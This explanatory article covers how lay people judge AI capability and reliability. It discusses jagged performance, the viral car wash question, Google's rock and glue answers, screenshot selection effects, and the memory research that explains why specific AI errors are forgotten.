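# How the public judges what AI can do, and why AI failures are hard to keep track of

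## What counts as an AI failure, and why failures are hard to predict

Public perception of artificial intelligence (AI) means the beliefs of people outside the field about what AI systems can do, how often they go wrong and how quickly they are improving. Most of these people are lay observers, who neither build nor study AI and judge it from their own use, hearsay and the news. They are usually thinking of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time.

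News about AI can puzzle a newcomer because AI systems solve some very hard problems and fail some easy ones. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's system, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct a day later. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that early in the same year, a man asked four popular chatbots, including Claude, whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, although he needed to bring the car.

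### Instances, modes, capability and reliability

A *failure instance* is one wrong or absurd output from one system on one occasion, such as Claude advising a man to walk to the car wash. Calling an output wrong requires a standard. In their research survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) count a response as a failure when it differs significantly from what one would expect in logic, relevance or fact.

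A *failure mode* is a type of error that many failure instances share. The advice to walk is an instance of one in which the answer follows a stated detail (the short distance) and misses an unstated requirement (the car must be there). *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias and shows Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek giving the same advice. A single screenshot doesn't show whether an error is part of a failure mode. Researchers usually begin with a simple test that exposes a glaring error, as Song and colleagues describe, and then run larger evaluations to find out how general the error is.

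*Capability* is what a system can do under good conditions. *Reliability* is how consistently it does what it can do, across repeated runs and rewordings. A customer-service bot that cancels a subscription when the customer types "cancel my subscription" has the capability. If it fails when the customer types "end my plan", or if the first wording works on Monday and fails on Tuesday, it has poor reliability. The two phrases come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, stresses that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one very reliable within its narrow range. It also found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Song and colleagues count unstable success as a kind of failure. On their view, a correct answer can be part of a failure if a trivial change to the question would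 have made it wrong.

An AI system has a *jagged profile* when it fails some tasks people find easy and succeeds at some they find hard. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, reports that a Google system won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading clock faces got 50.6% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

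### The jagged frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) concluded that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that it can do some tasks but not others that look equally hard. The paper reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used OpenAI's GPT-4. On 18 tasks inside the frontier, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and did better work than those without it. On a business case that the researchers had picked to lie outside the frontier, 84.5% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

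GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the word has stuck, and a group at Google DeepMind has since proposed a way to put a number on it. For each task, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by *σ*, the standard deviation of human scores:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The result, z, measures how far the model is above or below people, in units of ordinary human variation. Capping z (at 3 in either direction, in the paper's example) keeps one extreme score from outweighing the others. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all the tasks. A system has an index of zero if it differs from people by the same margin on every task, whether it is always better or always worse.

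Their worked example uses Google's own models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where human contestants average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, for a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, where people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, for a z-score of −1.02 and an index of 1.50 across the two tasks. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 and an index of 0.91, mostly because it did better on the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and another pair could have given quite different figures. But each model's two scores come from the same system, which is an advantage over the olympiad and clock example.

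The formula measures jaggedness relative to people, whose abilities are also uneven. Morris and colleagues would call a model smooth if it had the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people. A jagged model has a mix of strengths that looks strange to us, but a strange mix need not make a system difficult to use. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of conversation. This doesn't catch people out, because they know what a calculator is for.

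### Why users cannot see the gaps

Chatbots lack that clarity. They attempt almost any request, and their wrong answers tend to sound as confident as their right ones. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) calls their errors "local" and "opaque" because good and bad answers lie close together and the user doesn't know where the bad ones are.

Gans models the problem as a bridge whose pylons are questions to which the system has the right answer. Between two pylons, the system interpolates, estimating an answer from the nearest ones it has. If a question lies at distance *a* from one pylon and *b* from the other, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b), which is zero at the pylons and largest halfway between them. It is 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre span and 2 in the middle of an 8-metre span.

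Suppose the bridge alternates between 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends a fifth of the way on short spans and four fifths on long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It means that users run into a system's weak regions more often than an average over regions would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This makes every crossing safer, but the walker still spends 80% of it on the longer spans. Gans sees this as one reason why surprising failures persist while test scores climb.

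These conclusions are deduced from assumptions. The model assumes that a system's knowledge is scattered at random and that users ask questions from everywhere along the line, whereas real users return to what has worked for them. Gans allows for learning but shows that it is slow when tasks differ in many ways, because users then learn little about one task from success at another.

The people who build these systems can't predict failures much better than the public can. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes jaggedness as "easy to observe and hard to explain", because researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires in a large system, or whether the system computes them. The study therefore used a small artificial task with known parts. A neural network had to predict the next board in a series, and a good prediction depended on a sum from the current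 board and a setting carried over from earlier ones. As the network learned to predict, it also learned to compute the sums, but unevenly, and this unevenness accounted for some, but not all, of its wrong predictions. An observer who saw only the predictions could not have told in advance which boards would cause errors. It is not known how far this explanation applies to commercial chatbots.

Whether an AI fails can depend as much on how a question is worded as on its subject. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, a Science News article, describes a study of medical advice in which a volunteer described the symptoms in a test case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as a "terrible headache". The model suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, advice that could have killed a real patient. Slight changes in how symptoms were described led to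 dramatically different advice, and the researchers could not say why.

### Same question, different answer

A language model can give different answers even when the wording of the question is identical. The model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. The software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An unlucky pick near the start can lead to a different conclusion.

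A model's answers to the same question can vary widely. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the car wash question twenty times with the same accompanying instructions and answered correctly six times. If its true rate is 30%, two people who each ask once will get one right answer and one wrong answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). They could then reach opposite conclusions about the model, each supported by a genuine screenshot.

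Chatbot products generally send the model instructions on how to behave that the user never sees, and these affect its answers too. In the same experiment, the model gave no right answers in 20 attempts with a second set of instructions. With a third set, which contained only a scheme for structured reasoning, it was right 20 times out of 20, and then 100 out of 100 in a repeat.

A product name also doesn't refer to a single system. Companies sell several versions under one name, often with a smaller or older model for free users and a stronger one for subscribers. An early leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the clock-reading test, lists GPT-5 Chat at 32.8%, GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro at 11.1% each and GPT-5 Mini at 8.9%. "GPT-5 can't read a clock" is a fair summary of all four, but GPT-5 Pro scored only about a third as high as GPT-5 Chat. Specialists who track progress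 are even more specific about versions. Epoch AI, a research group, lists Claude Opus 4.1 with its release date and the amount of reasoning text it could write before answering.

Companies also replace the model behind a name, or rewrite its hidden instructions, without changing what users see on the screen. A user who repeats a question a month later may be testing a different system without knowing it. Some versions never reach the public. In August 2026, three months before the full proof, Anthropic announced a partial advance connected with the Riemann hypothesis and credited it to "an unreleased research version of Claude" (*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). Shared names therefore explain part of the newcomer's puzzle, since the Claude that does research mathematics may be a different system from the Claude on someone's phone. They don't explain all of it,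 because a single version, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, can be jagged by itself.

### Ability, error rate and belief

People who argue about AI often mix up what a system can do, how often it makes mistakes, and what the public believes about either, even though each needs different evidence.

One success can be enough to show that a system has an ability, provided that someone checks it and luck could not have produced it. A single valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that Claude can prove it. Measuring an error rate requires a count of all attempts, including the uneventful ones that nobody reports. The share of those attempts that fail is the *base rate*, and it can't be calculated from a collection of screenshots. Even a correct base rate is incomplete because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on specific tasks from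 one that fails at random equally often. If two assistants each get one request in ten wrong, but one assistant's errors always involve dates, its owner can learn to check the dates, while the other's owner has to check everything.

Beliefs are facts about people, and we learn them by asking people or watching what they do. Confusion starts when someone mistakes one kind of fact for another. For example, one person posts the car wash answer and concludes that AI cannot reason. Another tries the question, gets "drive", and concludes that the post was fake. Each has seen one answer from a system that may answer either way, and has treated it as a full account of what the system can do.

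The same person can also overestimate AI at one task and underestimate it at another. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a system excel at something may overestimate how well it does at its worst. Gans expects users to give a system work that it does unreliably and keep work that it would have done well. Suppose someone in early 2026 thought that chatbots read clocks as well as people do and that no AI could solve an olympiad problem. They would have rated AI far too high on clocks and far too low on mathematics, but if asked how good AI was in general, they might have given a moderate answer that looked sensible. A claim that the public overestimates AI therefore needs to specify a task and, because models change quickly, a version and a date.

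## Which failures people notice and pass on

An AI failure can change people's opinions only if someone notices it. Some failures are easy to spot, such as advice to eat a rock every day, because everyone knows that people shouldn't eat rocks. Errors in a physics explanation are harder to catch. The people most likely to ask for one don't know physics, and to them a wrong step looks much like a right one.

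### Errors that pass

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and usually an explanation. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, depending on the model.

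For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence, meaning the probability the program assigned to its own answer, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

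In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much doubt they expressed. Longer explanations made participants trust the answers more but didn't help them tell which were right. Participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the stated doubt matched the model's internal confidence.

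Participants who saw the exam questions also had to answer them, with the model's answer to help them. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

The participants missed errors because they didn't know the subject. The exam questions were too hard for most of them, and a nurse or an electrician asking about their own work would catch more. These models are also old. Current ones would get far more of the questions right, which would leave fewer errors to miss but wouldn't make the participants better at spotting them.

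People mostly post AI errors on questions whose answers they already knew, so these are the errors that others tend to hear about. The volunteer in the previous section who described a "terrible headache" had no reason to post a screenshot when GPT-4o suggested rest in a dark room, because the advice sounded sensible.

### Glue on pizza and a rock a day

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above search results for users in the United States. Within days, people were sharing absurd ones. One suggested glue to keep cheese from sliding off a pizza. Another said "you should eat at least one small rock per day" and credited geologists at UC Berkeley. The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, traced the rock advice to an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. The AI summary took the advice, including a tip to hide rocks in ice cream and peanut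 butter, from a copy of the article on the website of a company called ResFrac.

Google's blog post *AI Overviews* explained that hardly any serious web pages discuss how many rocks to eat. The system had found one of the few pages on the subject, a joke on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. The post also said that "practically no one asked" the rock question before the screenshots spread.

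Some of the screenshots were fake. Google said that supposed answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. It had an obvious interest in blaming forgers, but Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* also found that many of the most viral screenshots were fake, while confirming that the rock answer was real. Its reporter thought that the fakes hardly mattered, because once Google had recommended rocks, almost any screenshot seemed plausible.

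### When the wrong answer is the one people want

*Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody who asks how many rocks to eat really wants to know. The title's third example is how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", a question older models kept answering with two. The people asking it didn't need the answer either, since they could count the letters themselves.

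Sarkar argues that people ask these questions to get something to talk about. Someone who reads about Google's answer that people should eat rocks might try the question themselves. If Google has fixed the fault and now says that people shouldn't eat rocks, the true answer will disappoint them, because they wanted the silly one. Sarkar says that a question crosses a "discursive threshold" when the wrong answer becomes valuable enough as a talking point to count as the right one for the user's purpose.

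Someone who asks an AI a question in the hope of a silly reply is treating it as a private joke. When enough people do this, the joke becomes public, and we can assume that anyone who asks the question is joining in. Newcomers can then take part only if the AI reliably gets the answer wrong.

The joke also depends on imagining a naive user who would believe the answer, because glue on pizza is only worrying if somebody might try it. People who share the answer make clear that they wouldn't believe it themselves. Sarkar compares this to a theatre audience that agrees to believe in the play for an evening. He also uses the philosopher Robert Pfaller's idea of an illusion that nobody present holds but everyone attributes to some anonymous other person. More tentatively, he suggests that people partly see themselves in the naive user and are laughing at a mistake they fear making.

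Passing on an AI's silly answers makes conversation at parties, wins followers on social media and brings traffic to news sites. Sarkar does not mind this, but he objects when researchers use the same examples. He describes a workshop talk on responsible AI that consisted of little more than screenshots of stupid answers. He argues that such examples take up space that should go to real harms, and make those harms look frivolous by association. They also make the search for faults look like mischief, even though researchers have systematic methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He advises researchers to stop citing these answers as failures and to study them, if at all, as a social phenomenon.

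Sarkar's paper is an essay, and he didn't survey the people who posted the screenshots. His account fits the rock question very well, since almost nobody had asked it before. It fits the pizza answer less well, because cheese does slide off pizza and a cook could have asked about it sincerely.

A stronger objection is that AI errors do mislead some people. Sarkar concedes that someone without the shared background may believe a wrong answer, especially when it isn't obviously absurd, but he leaves such cases for later work. They are hard to set aside because real users can be misled, as the participants who accepted GPT-3.5's physics were. The newsletter Indicator reports that the same Google feature misidentified poisonous mushrooms and gave wrong advice on treating a rattlesnake bite.

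The jokes also drew attention to a problem that could affect more serious answers. A system that treats a satirical article about rocks as fact may do the same with a bad page about snakebites. After studying the odd results, Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on the use of forum posts in answers that could mislead. Sarkar is right that a talk about AI harms shouldn't rest on the rock answer, but that doesn't mean the answer wasn't a failure.

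### The car wash question

Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, posted the car wash question from the previous section on 15 February 2026, along with the same wrong answer from ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity. He had told the chatbots only that he wanted to wash his car and how far away the car wash was. His post reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it received 1,499 points and 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The failure was easy to share because the question is short, anyone can judge the answer, and anyone with a chatbot can repeat the test.

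Four days later, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reported a much larger test by Opper, a company that offers many firms' models through one service. Opper put the question to 53 of these models with no other instructions and made each choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 42 models chose walking and 11 chose driving.

Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five chose driving each time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose walking each time. The other 15 gave both answers, including GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. So not all AI systems failed the question, even in the week it went viral.

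Many people objected that humans would fail as well, so Opper had the polling company Rapidata put the same two options to about 10,000 people. Only 71.5% said "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better, and GPT-5 did about as well. Wunderlich had expected a far higher human score. It is unlikely that more than a quarter of adults would set off for a car wash without their car. Respondents only had to press one of two buttons and had little reason to think carefully, so someone skimming the question would see a short distance and press "walk". The survey didn't measure how many of those who chose "walk" were careless and how many understood the question differently.

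#### Is the question fair?

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* describes two camps on social media. Sceptics saw proof that AI isn't intelligent, while defenders called the question unclear.

The defenders have a point, because the question doesn't say where the car is, and someone who needs to get a dirty car to the car wash has little reason to ask how to travel. A listener who takes the question as sincere may guess that the situation is unusual, for instance that the car is already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking over and then driving the car through the wash, which fits this reading.

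But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the failures. The models had to state their reasons, and those that chose walking wrote about the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment. They didn't write that the car was already at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

*BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers for language models, includes a category of puzzles of this type, on which models averaged 40%. It attributes the failures to the training text, where walking is the sensible choice for nearly every short trip, and argues that this pattern outweighs the one fact that makes this trip different. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* adds evidence that the models don't lack that fact. When the researchers removed the distracting task and asked about the underlying point directly,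 models that had just failed could often supply it.

The most careful study of the question, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested seven downloadable models with the car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The correct answer is "drive" at every distance, because the car has to be at the car wash. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. When the trip was for coffee instead, they switched at a longer distance or not at all. Needing the car therefore made the models more likely to favour driving, but distance still determined which option they favoured.

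The study also bears on the dispute about fairness. Li and colleagues wanted scenarios on which people agree, so they had five people judge each version of 141 candidates and kept 100. The original car wash scenario failed, even after a rewrite. A candidate could fail for several reasons, including stilted wording or a problem with its companion version, so this doesn't prove that the question is ambiguous, but it does make it a poor choice as the sole test of a model's common sense.

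#### How newer models do

Marina Danilevsky, an IBM scientist, said the car wash question no longer works because it is on Reddit and models have learned it. That was too optimistic. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 answered "walk" and 12 gave the correct answer, "drive". When Opper polled 50 models, "walk" got 36 of 49 votes. These polls mix strong models with small, cheap ones. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, answered "drive" when Opper asked it, although that is a single answer. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, also answered correctly in an Opper poll, but it cited descriptions of the car wash test, so it may have looked up the solution.

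Asking models questions they haven't seen is a better way to find out whether they have improved. Li and colleagues did this in July 2026 with ten models and the 100 scenarios that had passed their checks. Sixteen scenarios were of the car wash type, in which an object has to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 96%, GPT-5.4 got 47% and Llama 4 Scout got 28%. On average, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. By mid-2026, the best models had overcome this failure on ordinary examples, but other well-known models had not. Companies have since released newer models.

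*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, also from July 2026, reports much worse results. The best of its 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of 1,145 items, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. But the researchers made these items by rewriting questions until a strong model failed them, then kept the ones that worked best. They say the test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. People on social media select questions in a similar but less rigorous way, trying many and keeping the ones that models fail.

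### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that AI systems give a billion answers a day and that one in a million is absurd enough to share. That makes

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 absurd answers a day.

A thousand absurd answers a day is far more than enough to fill a news feed. If use grows tenfold and the rate of absurd answers falls tenfold, one in ten million of the ten billion daily answers is absurd, and the total is still 1,000. If the rate falls only fivefold, the total rises to 2,000 a day, so people have twice as many absurd answers to screenshot even though the systems have improved.

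At the original rate, an individual user who asks ten questions a day would wait 100,000 days, or about 270 years, for an absurd answer. After the improvement, the wait would be about 2,700 years, assuming that use grew because more people joined in and not because each person asked more. Someone who judges AI by screenshots rather than by their own use has seen no change, even though the error rate has fallen by nine tenths.

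These figures are invented, and real ones are scarce. The closest figure in Google's post is the company's statement that AI Overviews broke its content policies on less than one in every 7 million unique queries. At that rate, a billion such queries would produce fewer than 143 violations. But the policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the rate leaves out summaries that are only ridiculous and can't be read as an error rate.

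Many people also look for absurd answers deliberately, whereas the calculation assumes that they come across them by accident while asking ordinary questions. Google noticed a wave of nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. If a model answers some question absurdly one time in ten, a person who asks it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one absurd answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Asking the car wash question once was enough with 33 of the models Opper tested, because they got it wrong every time. Once someone has found a question like that, the number of screenshots depends on how many people choose to make one, so it is almost useless for estimating how often the model fails in normal use. People can also forge screenshots of failures that never happened.

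### Successes are selected too

Impressive results reach the public in the same way. If a system completes a task on 5% of its attempts, someone who makes 60 attempts has a 95% chance of recording at least one success, and a video of that success looks the same as one of a system that never fails. A company that tries its model on many unsolved problems has good reason to announce the one it solves and little reason to list the rest. A proof that has been checked still shows a real ability, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

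In Opper's test of the car wash question, 11 of 53 models chose driving, the right answer, on the first attempt, so a friendly observer could have posted eleven screenshots of AI getting it right. Six of those models gave the wrong answer at least twice in the ten later attempts, and Perplexity's Sonar gave it all ten times. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with repetition, but the overall score hardly changed, going from 21% on the first attempts to 20% (106 of 530) on the later ones. Repetition did change which models looked good. GLM-4.7, which had failed on the first attempt, was right in six of the next ten.

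Some of the successes were also less impressive than they looked. When Sonar first chose driving, its explanation was that walking burns calories, producing food to replace them causes pollution, and driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. The explanation left out that the car had to be there. Li and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem. They paired each scenario with a nearly identical one that removed the hidden requirement, for example by replacing a couch that someone has to move with a lamp. All ten models sometimes chose the cautious option when nothing called for it, in 12% to 39% of cases, compared with 10% for people. An answer of "drive" may reflect the need to have the car there, or only a bias towards driving. One way to tell is to ask how to get to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car.

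A screenshot that shows only the answer hides this difference. In the experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in six of 20 attempts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* also recorded whether each response mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Only two of the six correct answers did. Five other responses mentioned it but didn't recommend driving.

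## Why people forget particular failures

A person who uses chatbots every day and follows the news about them may come across dozens of AI errors in a year but remember only two or three when a friend asks for examples, such as the rock answer, the car wash, or something about an invented reference. The others may still be in memory. *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)*, a study of how people recall their past successes, distinguishes between having an example in memory and finding it easily. Many forgotten failures would probably come back if someone mentioned the right detail.

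Psychologists have studied several processes that could produce this pattern, mostly in experiments using word lists, short passages and names. Applying their results to AI errors is an inference, because the experiments didn't test memory for those errors.

### The gist outlasts the details

According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, people store two separate records of an experience. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* describes them as verbatim traces, which capture surface features such as exact wording, and gist traces, which capture meaning. Someone who reads the words "pine", "oak" and "willow" may later remember only that they read the names of a few trees. If a researcher then asks whether "maple" was on the list, someone who still has the verbatim trace can say no, but someone with only the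 gist trace may say yes. Under the theory, verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner than gist traces.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for sources and finds that one of the articles doesn't exist. A month later, the student may remember the failure mode, that chatbots make up references, but not the details of this failure instance, such as the article's title, the question that led to it or which model answered. That is enough to make the student careful with the next reference, but it won't convince a friend who wants an example. If the friend suggests that the article was about Roman roads, the student may agree even if it wasn't.

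Memory for details can be weaker than memory for gist almost from the start. In *Effects of memory cue and interest in remembering and forgetting*, 29 participants scored 0.82 for gist and 0.62 for details after ten minutes. Researchers disagree about how quickly each then fades. *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* cites an experiment in which people remembered the gist of sentences better than the wording, but forgot both at the same rate. Even if both fade at the same rate, people would lose the details first. If scores of 0.82 and 0.62 both fell by 0.5, gist would be at 0.32 and details at 0.12.

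The study with 29 participants also found that details faded more slowly when the reminders were about details, and gist faded more slowly when they were about gist, although both differences were only just statistically significant. A specific question such as "What did AI tell you about your tax return?" might bring back more than a very general one such as "What has AI got wrong?"

### Similar errors blur together

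Similar memories also make each other harder to recall, which psychologists call interference. In experiments by Delos Wickens and his colleagues, people saw a set of three words, did a distracting task for a few seconds and then tried to recall the words. When every set came from one category, such as fruit, recall got worse from one set to the next. It improved again when the category changed, for instance to professions.

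An office worker who has caught a chatbot getting dates wrong twenty times may be unable to separate the error in the March report from the one in April. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) point out in *Availability* that people sometimes can't recall single occurrences, for example when there are many, when they aren't distinctive or when a long time has passed. People may then judge frequency by how strongly they associate two things. The office worker could therefore be right that the chatbot often gets dates wrong and still be unable to describe a single case.

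People remember an item more easily when it differs from those around it. The German psychiatrist Hedwig von Restorff demonstrated this in 1933 with lists of similar items that included one odd one. In a list of eight pieces of furniture and a chipmunk, people are most likely to remember the chipmunk. An AI's advice to eat rocks would likewise stand out from a year of wrong dates, and such distinctive errors are also the ones that go viral. The office worker's two or three examples may therefore include few of the errors that took the most time to fix.

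People remember bizarre material better than ordinary material mainly when they see the two together, and some experiments have found no benefit or even worse recall. Someone who scrolls through fifty absurd screenshots of AI failures in one evening may remember few of them.

### Losing track of the source

People often remember a piece of information but not where they got it. Marcia Johnson and her colleagues call working out the source of a memory source monitoring. They propose that people infer the source from features of the memory, such as how much sound or setting it includes. In one of their experiments, participants imagined words either in their own voice or in the voice of a speaker they had heard. Those who imagined the speaker's voice later found it harder to tell which words the speaker had actually said.

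Most chatbot answers are paragraphs of polite text in a similar window, so they offer few clues to help people remember where they came from. Someone who saw a wrong answer from Gemini in a friend's screenshot may later attribute it to ChatGPT, or remember getting the answer themselves. They may also remember a screenshot but forget that it turned out to be fake.

*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people remember which work they did with AI. When participants recognised an idea from an earlier session, they remembered whether it had come from AI an estimated 39% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 43% of their guesses were "AI". These figures imply that they would correctly attribute a recognised AI idea 65% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43), and that two in five of those correct answers would be lucky guesses. They remembered the source of texts they had developed from the ideas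 more often, about 62% of the time. The study didn't test memory for AI's mistakes, but it shows that people can forget the source even of work they took part in.

### Errors without an explanation

Johnson also worked with John Bransford on a well-known experiment, published in 1972, about how understanding affects memory. People listened to a passage about arranging things into groups and not doing too many at once. Each sentence was simple, but the passage made little sense to anyone who didn't know it was about washing clothes. People who were told the topic beforehand recalled about twice as many ideas as those who were never told. Being told after hearing the passage didn't help.

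Human mistakes usually have an obvious explanation, such as a colleague being tired, new to the job or in a hurry, but AI errors often don't. Even the researchers couldn't explain GPT-4o's inconsistent advice about headaches. A non-expert who sees a wrong date on Monday, a miscounted list on Wednesday and an invented quotation on Friday has little to connect them.

Specialists have categories that could help people remember errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites a list of eight types of chatbot error, including mathematical errors, faulty reasoning and fabrication. Someone who knows the list can recognise the type of an error when it happens. If the result with the washing passage carries over, reading the list a year later won't help a lay observer recall errors they have already forgotten. The rock answer, by contrast, came with an easily retold story about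 a machine taking a joke seriously, which may be another reason people remember it.

### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

What people remember can affect how common they think errors are. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often estimate how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and called this the availability heuristic. People can judge how easy it would be to think of examples without listing them. In one study, participants estimated in seven seconds how many flowers, Russian novelists or other items they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually named.

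The heuristic often works, because common things are generally easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the sexes reversed. People who tried to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 less famous ones. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In later experiments with the same method, repeating the less famous names made people recall more of them and give higher estimates of their number.

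A viral AI failure is easy to remember because it is distinctive and people hear about it repeatedly. A single failure, such as the rock answer, could therefore make AI errors seem common. Tversky and Kahneman give a similar example, in which seeing an overturned car makes an accident seem more likely for a while.

Their paper also describes a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The clinician remembers suicidal patients best and notices that nearly all of them were depressed. This makes the risk look high, but it leaves out the majority of depressed patients, who never attempt suicide. Similarly, someone who can think of three lawyers whose chatbots invented court cases may decide that AI is useless for legal work, without considering all the legal questions it answered correctly. People forget uneventful cases like these most easily, even though they need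 to count them to estimate the base rate.

The best-known demonstration of the heuristic has replicated less well. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people (69%) chose the first position for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. When a group of laboratories repeated the study with 3,088 participants, only 52% made this mistake for most of the letters. The bias appeared for K and L but not for R and V, and it was reversed for N.

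### When examples are hard to find

In these early studies, people recalled more of the examples that came to mind easily, so they might have judged by how easy recall felt or by how many names they could recall. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two by asking people to recall more examples than they comfortably could.

Schwarz and colleagues asked 40 women at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively. Earlier tests had shown that most people could easily produce eight or nine examples but struggled to get past ten. The women then rated their own assertiveness. Those who had described twelve assertive occasions gave themselves 5.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had described six, even though they had recalled more examples. Among the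 women who described unassertive behaviour, twelve examples led to higher ratings of assertiveness than six (6.2 and 5.2). The researchers concluded that people who found it hard to think of times they had been assertive took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

The result of this first experiment was only marginally significant, but a second, with 158 students, found the same pattern. It also ruled out the possibility that people had padded the long lists with weak examples, because judges who read a sample of the lists found the last two examples in the long lists at least as strong as the last two in the short ones.

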